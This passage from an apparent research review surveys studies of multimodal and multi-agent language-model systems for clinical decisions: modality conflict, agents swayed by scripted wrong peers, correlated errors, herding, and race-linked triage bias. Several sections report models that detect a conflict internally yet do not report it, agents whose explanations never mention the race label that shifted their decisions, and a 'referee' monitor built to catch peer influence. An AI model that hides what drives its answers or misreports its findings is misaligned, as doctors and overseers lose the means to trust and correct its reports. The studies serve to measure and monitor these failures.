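In the CLEVR-CONFLICT experiments, LLaVA's answer became fixed around the middle of the network, while Qwen's preference flipped sharply in the late layers. Replacing the MLP outputs in these regions reversed 73.3% of the cases in which Qwen had followed the text, but only 23.4% of LLaVA's. *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* attributes the gap to the decision being concentrated in Qwen and distributed in LLaVA. Adding a fixed vector to the models' internal activations could shift them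 towards either modality without retraining. A single model therefore has something like an arbitration rule, but it isn't written down, so a doctor can't inspect it as they could EndoGov's priority list.

The model may also detect a conflict without resolving or reporting it. *Challenges in Understanding Modality Conflict in Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Michaels and colleagues, 2025) found a signal of conflict in the intermediate layers of LLaVA-OV-7B, and different attention patterns for detecting the conflict and resolving it. *Uncertainty, Not Concealment* (Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter, 2026) tested four models on chest X-rays paired with reports that didn't match. A simple classifier could detect the mismatch from the models' internal activity, but the models tended not to report it. Neither strengthening the internal signal nor forcing a choice between two answers made them report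 it. This is one argument for separate reports, which ordinary software can compare, as it does for the two cancer stages in the gastrointestinal system.

Even with a single modality, a model can face a conflict between an image and its own expectations. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) tested eleven open models on pictures that contradict such expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. The models followed the image in 64% to 82% of these conflicts. They did so more often when the image was clear or the expectation was weak, but these two factors together explained only 3% to 10% of the variation between cases. Switching off 20 attention heads that carry the image's evidence into the answer reversed between 2% and 25% of the cases where the model had followed the image, depending on the model. Amplifying those heads changed the answer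 to match the image in only 12% to 33% of the cases where the model had followed its expectation.

Giving the image its own agent wouldn't prevent this kind of error, because the expectation comes from the model's training. A pathology agent could misreport an unusual slide as a common one without seeing another agent's report.

### Contradictory notes beside a chest X-ray

Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, asked models whether chest X-rays were normal or abnormal. Each of the 1,000 cases paired an X-ray with a clinical text, and the researchers could replace either one with that of a patient who had the opposite diagnosis. They scored answers against the original patient's diagnosis.

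| What the model received | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray and matching text | 83% | 83% |
| X-ray with the opposite text | 18% | 17% |
| Text with the opposite X-ray | 82% | 82% |
| Text alone | 83% | 83% |
| X-ray alone | 67% | 68% |

One would expect these figures if the models had ignored the X-ray. A reader using only the text would be right 83% of the time with the matching text and 17% with the opposite text.

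But relying on the text isn't obviously a mistake here. If the text verdict is right 83% of the time for both normal and abnormal cases, its likelihood ratio is 0.83/0.17, or about 4.9. For an X-ray verdict that is right 67% of the time, the ratio is about 2. If their errors are independent, the odds favour the text by about 2.4 to 1 when they disagree. A governance agent that received separate verdicts from the same readers should therefore also follow the text, and it would fail the planted test in much the same way. To do better, it would need a stronger X-ray reader, or one whose stated confidence showed when the X-ray was clear enough to outweigh the text.

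A model can have good overall accuracy while making little use of the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tests several systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. Four of them used the X-ray, but kept about half of their correct answers when the researchers replaced it with one that had the opposite label. A medical model that saw only the question scored 55.3%, more than two of the systems that also saw the X-ray. A comparison between fusion and specialist agents should include the same swap, because otherwise the fusion model's score may be a poor measure of how it combines evidence.

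### When one confident modality misleads the rest

*When One Modality Sabotages the Others* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) defines "modality sabotage" as a confident error in one modality that overrides the other evidence and misleads the combined result. Judging each modality separately is supposed to prevent this failure. The paper counts sabotage as potential when a modality puts at least 70% of its confidence on a wrong answer, and as successful when the combined answer is that same wrong answer.

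The researchers looked for this in video clips of people expressing emotions. Software first turned each clip into three texts: a transcript, a description of the voice, and a description of the face and posture. Three agents each read one of the texts, and a fourth read all three. Each agent listed possible emotions and gave each one a confidence from 1 to 100. The system then added up the confidences for each emotion and chose the one with the highest total.

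This rule can let sabotage succeed because one overconfident agent can outweigh two that agree. If the transcript and face agents each give 40 to sadness and the voice agent gives 95 to anger, anger leads 95 to 80 before the fourth agent's scores are added.

The table compares the accuracy of a single call that saw all three descriptions with that of the four agents together.

| Dataset | GPT-5-nano, one call | GPT-5-nano, four agents | GPT-4o-mini, one call | GPT-4o-mini, four agents |
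|---|---|---|---|---|
| MER | 38% | 33% | 35% | 23% |
| MELD | 27% | 36% | 30% | 45% |
| IEMOCAP | 28% | 29% | 28% | 24% |

The agents did much better on MELD, worse on MER, and about the same or slightly worse on IEMOCAP. So separate readings don't reliably improve the decision, at least when combined this way. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separation, because one of the four agents received all the evidence, and the four agents used more computation than the single call.

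Audio was the most frequent saboteur, and text contributed most to correct answers. Each agent rated the quality of its own input, but weighting the agents by these ratings usually made little difference, and on MELD it cut GPT-5-nano's accuracy by eight points. Zhang and colleagues mostly report potential sabotage, which doesn't require the final answer to be wrong, so their counts are upper bounds on the damage. Their method is more useful for identifying which modality tends to mislead a system than for preventing it from doing so.

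### Six ways to spread facts across modalities

Modalities can interact in ways other than contradiction, and a model that handles contradiction badly might still benefit from having all the evidence. *Compose and Fuse* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested six patterns of interaction with simple logic puzzles. In a typical puzzle, the model is given the fact "Bob is curious" and the rule that curious people are purple, and chooses what follows from four options. The facts could appear as text, speech or a diagram, while the rules were always text. The researchers ran 1,000 puzzles per condition on four open models with 5.6 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training).

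| Pattern | What the modalities contain | Average accuracy | Change from text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The same decisive fact in each | 90.7% | −5.7 points |
| Alternative | A different fact in each, any of which is enough | 98.7% | +1.7 points |
| Entailment | One step of a chain in each, with the last step in text | 83.2% | −12.8 points |
| Independence | The decisive fact in one, distractions in the others | 70.3% | −24.2 points |
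| Contradictory | Facts that lead to different answers | No correct answer | Not applicable |
| Complementary | One of three facts that a rule needs together | 52.0% | −42.6 points |

Only the alternative pattern improved on text alone, which was already close to perfect. Its gain over speech or diagrams alone was larger, at 13 to 15 points. Repeating the same fact in every modality also improved on speech or diagrams alone, but not on text alone.

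When the modalities contradicted each other, the models didn't always favor the one they handled best. Baichuan chose the diagram's answer 49.0% of the time and the text's 33.7% of the time, even though in the independence puzzles it was right 60.2% of the time with diagrams alone and 94.8% with text alone. Qwen2.5-Omni leaned towards speech, and the other two models towards text.

The complementary result may matter more for cancer decisions. The models did worse when the three facts came in three forms than when all three came as diagrams (73.2%), so poor diagram reading can't fully explain the errors. The POLE rule similarly needs both a gene result and a stage. If specialists wrote both findings as text, a governance agent would have a task closer to the text-only puzzle, on which the models averaged 94.6%. But the text in those puzzles was accurate from the start, whereas a specialist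 can make mistakes when it turns an image into words.

### Recognising the facts first and reasoning second

A single model can also write down the findings first. Wang and colleagues asked three of their models to list all the facts in one prompt and then answer the question in another. Accuracy rose substantially in all three. The models had recognised the facts almost perfectly on their own, so the difficulty lay in recognising and reasoning in a single pass. Making the models spread their attention more evenly in the first four layers also raised accuracy. A single model can therefore get some of the benefit of specialist reports without separate agents. However, Wang and colleagues ran these tests on the independence pattern, where a model has to find one decisive fact among distractions, so the tests don't show whether the same steps would help in the contradictory or complementary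 cases.

*Mixed Signals* tests a similar remedy on contradictions, in which a model analyses each modality separately before combining the results. The benefit varied a lot with the modality and with the model's overall performance on the task.

*Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) reports the most useful experiment, because it separates the effect of working in stages from the effect of withholding evidence. The experiment uses 499 pictures of odd scenes, each paired with a false sentence describing what one would normally expect. In the two-call versions, a "witness" first describes the picture, and an arbiter then answers from that description and the sentence. The arbiter is instructed to follow the witness if the witness is confident and contradicts the sentence. These versions differ only in whether the witness sees the sentence.

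| Model | One call | One call, with a stronger instruction to trust the image | Two calls, witness sees the sentence | Two calls, witness doesn't see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9% | 50.5% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 66.7% | 80.8% | 81.8% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 41.7% | 62.3% | 75.6% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3% | 71.3% | 71.7% | 79.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 49.3% | 68.3% | 64.0% | 58.8% |
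| Qwen3-Instruct | 77.8% | 76.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |

The last two columns approximate the sealed and shared conditions needed for a direct test of epistemic independence. Withholding the sentence raised GPT-5.1's score by 20.5 points and four other models' scores by 3.5 to 8.2 points, but lowered Kimi-K2.5's by 5.2 points. Moving from one call to two with the sentence still visible changed every model's score more than withholding the sentence did, although Qwen3-Instruct's score fell. That move adds both a second stage and the rule that favours the witness. The rule alone may account for much of the gain, since a stronger instruction in a single call did almost as well for Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

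The picture was right in every case, so a rule that favours pictures was bound to look good. In a hospital, the scan would sometimes be misleading. The witness was also isolated only from a sentence of outside text. Another specialist's reasoned report might be more persuasive or more useful.

The size of the effect also depends heavily on which model wrote the text. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the sentences for the main test. GPT-5.1 scored 26.3% with no sentence and 17.8% with one meant to describe the odd scene correctly, which is hard to explain if the sentences were clear. Lai and Huang then had GPT-4o rewrite the text for 100 of the pictures. With the new false sentences, GPT-5.1 scored 68% in one call and 85% in two calls with the sentence withheld. The other three models in this check scored higher with one call than with two: 89% against 85% for Gemini 2.5, 84% against 68% for Qwen3-Instruct,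 and 88% against 72% for Kimi-K2.5. Before relying on isolation, a designer would need to test it on the model and kind of report the system will use.

### Failures that persist in newer models

Misleading text in images still affected strong models in 2026. In *SIGNPOST-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) edited the signs in 5,111 photographs to suggest the wrong place, then asked 20 models for the location. The median error rose from 282 to 1,347 kilometres. Depending on the model, between 6.5% and 20.1% of answers fell within 50 kilometres of the place suggested by the edited sign. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figure was 8.0%. The models had to answer without reasoning step by step, which may have made them easier to mislead. Assigning the photograph to a separate image agent wouldn't help, because the false sign is part of the photograph.

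Irrelevant material seems to distract newer models less than older ones. When Restrepo and colleagues added five unrelated medical reports to a chest X-ray case, the score of the older LLaVA 1.5 fell from 79% to 66%, but GPT-5's fell only from 86% to 84% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 86% to 85%. This weakens the argument that specialist agents are necessary to keep prompts short, though a real patient's record can be far longer than five reports.

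Models from the second half of 2026 still rely on expectations when an image is poor. Vankadaru and DuTell repeated part of their experiment on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Blur and noise made all three less likely to follow the image. When the researchers cropped a picture to the unexpected object, the models gave the answer that matched the image in 83% to 91% of cases, compared with 30% to 51% for a random crop of the same size. Relying on expectations is sensible when the object is missing, but a specialist that does so needs to report that it couldn't see the object.

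Simple misreading of images also remains common. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tests tasks such as counting regions in a drawing. People averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. In November, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer models on 544 questions that are easy for people. It grouped the questions into sets of four similar ones and gave a model credit for a set only if it answered each question correctly on all four tries. On the vision questions, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon 69.9% and Claude Fable 5.2 62.4%. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers.

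Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high improved its vision score only from 66.8% to 69.9%, while its score on mathematical and algorithmic questions rose from 55.1% to 97.5%. These questions contain no deliberate conflict between modalities, and the researchers chose them because earlier models had failed on them, so the scores don't predict how often a model would misread a tissue slide. They do suggest that an image specialist could send a governance agent a false finding even if it worked in isolation.

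On average across the models, about half of the missing reliability came from questions a model answered correctly on some tries and wrongly on others. Having a specialist read an image several times could therefore expose some of its mistakes. The other half came from questions the model got wrong on every try. For these, repeated readings would agree on the wrong answer, and a conflicting report from another modality might be the only warning.

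## Whether the agents judge independently

Whether keeping specialists apart improves decisions depends partly on how much seeing other agents' answers harms an agent's judgement, and on whether agents that work apart make different mistakes. If they make the same mistakes, their agreement is little evidence that they are right. Researchers have tested both questions, but mostly with agents that all read the same evidence.

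### Two peers with the same wrong answer

The most direct medical test is *Agents Catching Agents* (Cajas Ordóñez, Munnangi and colleagues, 2026), from the research group MIT Critical Data. A model judged a case alone, then judged it again after seeing the answers of two "peers", which the researchers had scripted to give the same wrong answer. All the models were Gemini 2.5 Flash or the smaller Flash-Lite, which are far behind current ones.

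| Evidence | Cases | Gave the wrong answer alone | Gave it after seeing the peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 40 | 0%, by design | 38% (15 cases) |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 150 | at most 5% | 61% (92 cases) |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 (chest X-rays) | 35 | 40–46% | 97–100% |
| SUPPORT2 (intensive-care records) | 115 | about 29% | 100% |

The NIH result looks the most alarming partly because the model already gave the wrong answer in almost half of those cases when it judged alone. The peers raised that share by 54 to 57 percentage points. The 35 images came from only ten patients, and allowing for that, the increase could be anywhere from 36 to 68 points.

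The CheXpert result is more worrying. Alone, the model correctly judged whether an X-ray showed a support device for 143 of the 150 images. After two "senior radiologists" gave the wrong answer, it got 85 of those 143 wrong. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues don't present this as a clean measure of peer influence, because they had no independent second reading for comparison. But random variation is very unlikely to explain 85 reversals.

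The peers in the MedQA test gave answers without arguments, so their agreement alone was enough to sway the model. A single peer with an arbitrary wrong answer had no effect in 20 cases. In another 100 cases, the model adopted a wrong answer 42% of the time when it was stated confidently and 14% of the time when it was hedged. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) similarly found that an agent's accuracy fell as the opposing group grew, as its members became more capable and as their arguments became longer.

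Instructions can provide some of the protection that separation is meant to provide. On 120 hard MedQA questions, the model adopted its peers' wrong answer 64% of the time with no special instruction, 37% with a warning that the peers might be wrong, and 12% when the prompt framed the task as a critical review. The peers were always wrong, so these figures don't show how often a more critical agent would reject correct answers.

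Separating the agents also doesn't remove every outside opinion from their prompts. In another test, the researchers replaced the peers with a false "pre-screening" result from an automatic system. This raised the share of wrong answers by 22 to 26 percentage points on MedQA, but changed only one of the 150 CheXpert readings. A specialist that never sees another agent's report could still follow a mistaken software flag in the patient's record.

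### Asking again in private

In a hospital, nobody would know in advance which answer was right or what an agent would have said alone. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues therefore tested a "referee" agent that can detect peer influence without the correct answer. It works in three steps:

1. It reads the discussion and finds the answer that most of the peers gave.
2. It asks the agent the original question again, without showing it the discussion.
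3. It raises a flag if the agent's public answer matched the peers' and its private answer doesn't.

For example, the referee flags a case if an agent agrees with two peers that an X-ray shows no support device but reports one when it sees the X-ray alone.

On MedQA, the referee caught all 15 cases of influence, but this was guaranteed because the private question repeated the test that had defined those cases. On the NIH images, which were a fairer test, it caught 79% of the cases of influence, and 88% of its flags were correct. On a larger set of 417 X-rays from another hospital, it caught 64%, and only 48% of its flags were correct. A rerun gave different results for about half of those 417 cases, which the researchers attribute to a change in the software that drew labels on the images.

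A simpler monitor flagged every case in which the agent agreed with its peers. On MedQA it flagged all 40, so it couldn't distinguish influence from honest agreement. A language model that read only the discussion caught 93% of the cases on text, with no false alarms. On the NIH images it was no better than flagging every agreement. But the model never saw the X-rays, so the result is weak evidence of how well a model with access to them would do.

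The referee also doesn't distinguish harmful influence from helpful influence. To measure false alarms, the researchers ran a version of the MedQA test in which both peers gave the correct answer. The referee raised 7 flags in 65 cases. Under its rule, it could raise a flag only if the agent's private answer was wrong, so the peers had corrected a mistake in each of these cases. A governance agent that restored the private answer after every flag would have brought those mistakes back.

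A system that stores each specialist's first report doesn't need to ask for the private answer again. It can compare the first report with any later revision and send the case for review if they differ.

### When the peers are sometimes right

*Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) examined agents whose answers were unscripted and could be right or wrong. Three agents with different medical roles answered an exam question separately. A coordinator summarised their analyses in a short report, and each agent read it and voted again. The study repeated this with three open models on 1,272 English questions and 2,000 Vietnamese ones.

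After consultation, the agents agreed much more often but were hardly more accurate. On the English questions, the share of unanimous votes rose from 56–90%, depending on the model, to 84–97%. The accuracy of the final answers was within 0.8 points of that of a simple majority vote taken before consultation.

The reason is that agents gave way to the majority almost as readily when they were right as when they were wrong. When two agents gave the same wrong answer and the third was right, the third switched to the wrong answer in 59% to 72% of cases. When the third was wrong and the other two were right, it switched to their answer in 63% to 78% of cases.

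With Qwen3-32B on the English questions, the majority was right in 60.5% of the two-to-one splits and the lone agent in about 28%, so an agent that knew only that it was outnumbered would do better to switch. This is close to the reasoning behind an informational cascade, and it has the same drawback, because the final vote no longer shows that anyone disagreed.

That drawback matters most in a system that refers doubtful cases to a doctor. The researchers measured how well agreement between the agents separated right answers from wrong ones, using an AUC where 50 is chance. Across all the models and both sets of questions, the AUC was 62 to 69 before consultation and 54 to 57 after. On the English questions, answers that were unanimous from the start were right 81% to 94% of the time. Answers that became unanimous after a two-to-one split were right only 58% to 63% of the time, even though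 the final vote was unanimous in both cases.

A simulation tested whether greater agreement alone could cause this loss. When lone dissenting agents gave way only if they were wrong, agreement remained about as informative as before, with an AUC of 61 to 68. The loss came from agents giving way whether or not they were right. It persisted when three different models took part and when the agents read each other's full analyses instead of a summary.

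An easy remedy is to base referrals on the first votes, even if the agents go on to consult. Suppose a hospital let Qwen3-32B's team answer the 80% of English questions on which it agreed most and sent the rest to a doctor. Ranking the questions by the first votes would leave 10.2% of the team's answers wrong, compared with 15.5% using the votes after consultation, which is barely better than the 16.7% with no referrals.

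First votes don't reveal every error, because separate agents can all make the same mistake. With Qwen3-32B, the agents were unanimous and wrong on 8.2% of the English questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) reports that 13.4% of unanimous votes on MedQA were wrong in another multi-round system. Its method looks for these errors by checking whether the reasons behind the votes are consistent and by searching for evidence against the answer. This raised the AUC for unanimous votes from chance (50) to about 70, which is useful but leaves many errors undetected.

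### Herding in larger groups

The cascade models from 1992 predict that early choices can steer everyone who comes later. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 language models and 48 newly generated songs, which the models judged from titles and lyrics. Each agent picked four songs to read and decided which to recommend. In one "world" of 1,440 agents, no agent saw earlier recommendations. In 16 other worlds of 720 agents each, every agent saw how many recommendations each song already had, and in half of these worlds the most popular songs also came first in the list.

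Seeing the counts moved all 13 models away from the choices they made independently. When the list was also sorted by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its popularity in the independent world did, for every model. On average, agents moved about nine times as far from independent judgement as people did in a similar experiment when they saw only the counts, and about four times as far when the list was also sorted. The comparison is only approximate because the people listened to real music and chose what to download.

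Models that reason before answering and models with higher scores on general tests of ability herded less. GPT-5 came close to the human level of herding under strong influence. The newest model in the experiment was Claude Sonnet 4.6, so current models might herd even less. Taste in songs also has no correct answer, and an agent with no strong preference loses little by following the crowd.

### Good reasons to change an answer

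These experiments show that agents are easy to influence, but they can't show that specialists should work separately. In the MIT tests the peers were wrong by design, so every switch to their answer counted as a failure. The model had no way to detect that they were wrong. Assuming that all three readers are right 80% of the time and make independent errors, the odds are 4 to 1 that two peers who disagree with the model on a yes-or-no question are right, so a sensible human reader might switch as well.

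The peers also had no new evidence, since they judged the same question or X-ray as the agent they influenced. A peer's answer could still reveal a misreading, but it couldn't add any information about the patient. Specialists that read different modalities can give each other new evidence. In EndoGov's missed p53 cases, for example, a report of a high-grade tumour would have given the molecular agent a good reason to check again. *PACE* makes the more general point that an agent whose own evidence doesn't settle the question can become reliably right only by receiving information from others.

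*Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026) distinguishes two reasons an agent may change its answer. It may have received useful evidence or a better argument, or it may be responding to social pressure, such as another agent's confidence. Both look the same in a record of votes. A test could tell them apart by giving a specialist agent either a colleague's findings without a conclusion ("high-grade, very abnormal nuclei") or a conclusion without findings ("high risk"). If agents changed correct answers mainly after reading conclusions, a designer could let them share findings but not conclusions, instead of preventing them from sharing anything.

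None of the peer experiments tested whether judging each modality separately stops conflicting evidence from spreading. The closest evidence comes from Peng and colleagues' hospital-referral system. Its agents did better when they exchanged their reasoning, but they also got extra computation, which could explain the improvement.

### Separate agents that make the same mistakes

Agents that never see each other's answers can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, they chose the same wrong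 option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

After adjusting for other features, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 2 points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models also agreed on them more often, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues found no public statement of a direct link between them.

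These figures show that when two models are both wrong, they tend to make the same mistake. Error independence depends on whether one model's failure makes another's more likely, which the figures don't show. Two models could mostly fail on different questions and still pick the same tempting option whenever both got the same question wrong.

*Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, argues that if every agent has the same blind spot, their shared failure looks like confirmation to a person or program monitoring them. It recommends treating unanimous agreement on an ambiguous or unfamiliar case as a possible warning, and adding checks that work differently from the agents, such as fixed rules or human review. Its main evidence is the study by Kim and colleagues, so it doesn't add independent support for the size of the problem.

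Newer studies measure the correlation between errors directly. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge how two sentences relate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates. Zhang collected daily stock recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The last column of the table gives the effective number of judges in a panel of three, calculated with the formula.

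| Study | Agents compared | Error correlation | Three such agents are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Different models | 0.39 | 1.7 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | Different models | 0.59 | 1.4 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Different models | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | One model, asked repeatedly | 0.91 | 1.1 |
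| Zhang | Different models | 0.96 | 1.0 |

Even the lowest of these correlations has a large effect. For two agents that are each wrong in 10% of cases, a correlation of 0.39 raises the share of cases in which both are wrong from 1% to 4.5%. Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same item. When all nine agreed, they were right in about 91% of cases.

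Zhang's figure is the least informative because, in a calm market, the three models recommended buying in about 97% of the cases where all of them made a call. Models that nearly always recommend buying will be right and wrong together, whatever their reasoning. The figure does show that questioning models separately offers little protection against a bias they all share.

People's errors are also correlated, but apparently less so. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. These figures come from earlier research that used different questions, so the gap may partly reflect the choice of questions.

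### Whether different models help

Some evidence supports Törnberg's advice to choose reviewers from different model families. In the estimation study, the error correlation was 0.91 for repeated answers by one model and 0.59 for answers by different models. A hospital that runs all its specialist agents on copies of one model therefore probably loses some independence between their judgments.

The family or company behind a model is a much weaker guide to independence. The same study did not detect a higher correlation between models of the same family than between other models. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found that pairs with a common training lineage agreed on 42.0% of their errors, compared with 43.9% for pairs from different lineages, though the comparison covered only 36 pairs. Together with the small company effects that Kim and colleagues found, this suggests that using models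 from different families or companies adds little independence.

A panel of models that decides by majority vote can be less accurate than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote can't identify which model is right.

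*PACE* recommends measuring how much models' errors overlap instead of assuming that different models are independent. For a medical system, this would mean running the candidate models on past cases with known answers and counting how often they fail on the same patients.

### Different evidence and shared causes

The agents in all these measurements answered the same question from the same input. Specialists that read different modalities should do better, because many of their mistakes have separate causes. A badly stained slide can mislead the pathology agent without affecting the gene test. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) makes this argument for forecasting. When every agent sees the same evidence, anything misleading in it misleads them all. Averaging can cancel some of the errors if the evidence is divided among the agents.

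A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose each agent's error is the sum of a part that all the agents share and a part of its own, and that the two parts are unrelated. If every agent has the same mix, the correlation between any two agents' errors is

correlation = shared variance / (shared variance + own variance)

where variance measures how large the errors typically are. In an invented case, the base model's habits contribute 1 unit of variance, misleading patient notes that appear in every prompt contribute 1, and each agent's own modality contributes 2. The correlation is then 2/4 = 0.5, and three agents are worth 1.5 independent ones. Taking the notes out of the prompts lowers it to 1/3, so that the three agents are worth 1.8. If the agents also ran on models with unrelated habits, the correlation would fall to zero.

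But removing the notes also removes useful information, because notes are often right. An image agent that doesn't know the patient's age or symptoms may make more mistakes of its own, so a lower correlation doesn't guarantee a better decision. Doctors face the same trade-off when they read a scan without the clinical history.

Some causes of shared error would remain even if every agent had its own model and prompt. A sample with very little tumour tissue could mislead both the slide reading and the gene test, and so could a mix-up of patients at the laboratory. Keeping the reports separate can't prevent this, and if the two specialists agreed, the governance agent would have no reason to flag either problem.

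It isn't clear how strongly the specialists' errors correlate in a real system with one specialist per modality. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) warns against applying its rates of shared failure on text to image-based radiology, where mistakes can also come from misreading the image. The specialists in a system like EndoGov answer different questions, so a researcher measuring the correlation there would have to check whether the molecular agent misses more mutations in patients whose slides the pathology agent has misread.

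### A shared bias that discussion didn't remove

A detail that appears in every agent's prompt can push all of them in the same direction. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) copied 120 real emergency cases, changing only the patient's race. Teams of five agents, all running on the same model, assigned each patient an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The agents first answered separately, then discussed the case for two rounds, and a final step combined their answers. The researchers ran each combination of five models and four communication patterns three times.

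Changing the label from White to Black made the team's average decision more urgent in 57 of the 60 runs and made no difference in the other three. The effect was small, at most 0.069 of a level for any combination of model and communication pattern. If each change was a single level, the largest effect would be a net shift for about 7 patients in 100. The consistent direction is striking because independent random errors would have shifted the average both ways.

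The agents were already biased before they talked to each other. When they answered separately, changing the label changed the urgency by at least one level in 6% to 11% of cases, depending on the model, and most of these changes made the Black version more urgent. Discussion didn't reliably widen or narrow the average gap, which grew in 12 of the 20 combinations, stayed the same in one and shrank in seven.

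In one case, three of the five agents rated the Black version more urgent than the White version, and the other two rated them equally urgent. After one round of discussion, those two joined the majority. Keeping the agents separate would have preserved their disagreement, but a majority vote on their first answers would still have rated the Black version more urgent.

Correcting the bias at the final step didn't work either. Wang and colleagues removed every mention of race from the information that reached that step, and separately instructed it to be fair. Neither change moved the gap by more than about 0.02 of a level, because the agents' urgency levels already contained the bias. Asking each agent to correct its own bias made the gap larger in 17 of the 20 combinations. The agents' explanations didn't reveal the bias. In a rerun with two models, the researchers collected 1,983 explanations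 from cases where the two versions received different decisions, and none mentioned race.

Re-asking each agent privately would also miss this bias, since an agent gives the same skewed answer when it is alone. To detect it, a monitor would have to change the suspected detail and run the whole system again. Wang and colleagues recommend this kind of audit, which compares the system's decisions on two versions of the same patient.

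The simplest fix was to leave race out of every agent's prompt, which removed the gap by design and barely changed accuracy. The researchers also gave each agent a version with a different demographic label. When all five agents could read one another's answers, the gap between the agents that saw the Black and White versions fell by 67% to 94%. This gap is within a team, so it isn't directly comparable with the gap in the original teams' final decisions.

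The agents in this experiment were copies of one model and all read the same full case, so they were more likely to share a bias than a team of specialists would be. A program that only copies a gene test result doesn't need to know the patient's race. But if a designer adds the same patient summary to every specialist's prompt, perhaps to help them interpret their own evidence, this recreates the conditions of the experiment even if the specialists never see one another's reports.

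## What is lost when evidence is divided among agents

In most of the experiments on peer influence and shared errors, every agent read the same case. When each agent holds only part of the evidence, some teams do better than a single model that reads everything, and others do far worse.

### One document per agent

Web searches often return documents that disagree. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a dataset of such cases, and MADAM-RAG, a system that gives each document to its own agent. In one example, the question is when Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963, for the basketball player, and another gives 1956, for a professor with the same name. A third gives 1998, which is false. To score, a system has to give both correct years and leave out the false one.

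RAMDocs has 500 questions, each with an average of 2.2 correct answers and 5.5 documents, about 3.8 of which support a correct answer. The rest are either irrelevant or real documents in which the researchers replaced the correct answer with a plausible wrong one.

Each MADAM-RAG agent first answers from its own document alone. An aggregator, which acts as a governance agent, compares the answers and writes a joint answer with an explanation. The agents read the joint answer and explanation and may revise their own answers. The process runs for up to three rounds and stops early if no agent changes its answer.

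Each table cell gives the score of one model that read all the documents, followed by the agents' score. FaithEval contains false documents but only one right answer per question, while AmbigDocs has several right answers and no false documents.

| Model | RAMDocs | FaithEval | AmbigDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.6% → 34.4% | 27.3% → 43.1% | 54.2% → 58.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.6% → 26.4% | 38.5% → 57.7% | 41.2% → 52.7% |
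| GPT-4o-mini | 25.0% → 28.0% | 21.0% → 38.5% | 51.5% → 63.0% |

Dividing the documents helped in all nine comparisons. With Llama on FaithEval, three rounds scored 5.3 points higher than one round, so the agents must have reached 37.8% in the first round, before any of them knew what the others had found. The first round therefore accounts for 10.5 points of the 15.8-point gain. Discussion added the rest, so it did no overall harm here. The first-round gain is fairly good evidence that separate reading can help, although the agents used several model calls and the single model used only one.

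Replacing the aggregator with a plain list of the agents' answers lowered the score by 19 points. But a list will nearly always fail when a single wrong answer ruins the score, so this shows only that something, not necessarily a language model, has to remove the false answers.

Even with the agents, Llama got about two thirds of the RAMDocs questions wrong. In a test on 200 questions that each had two right answers, adding between one and three false documents cut the single model's score by 46%. The agents' score also fell, though it stayed higher. A doctored document reads like a genuine one, so the agent that holds it has little basis for rejecting it. The aggregator can compare it only with the other reports and with what the model learned in training.

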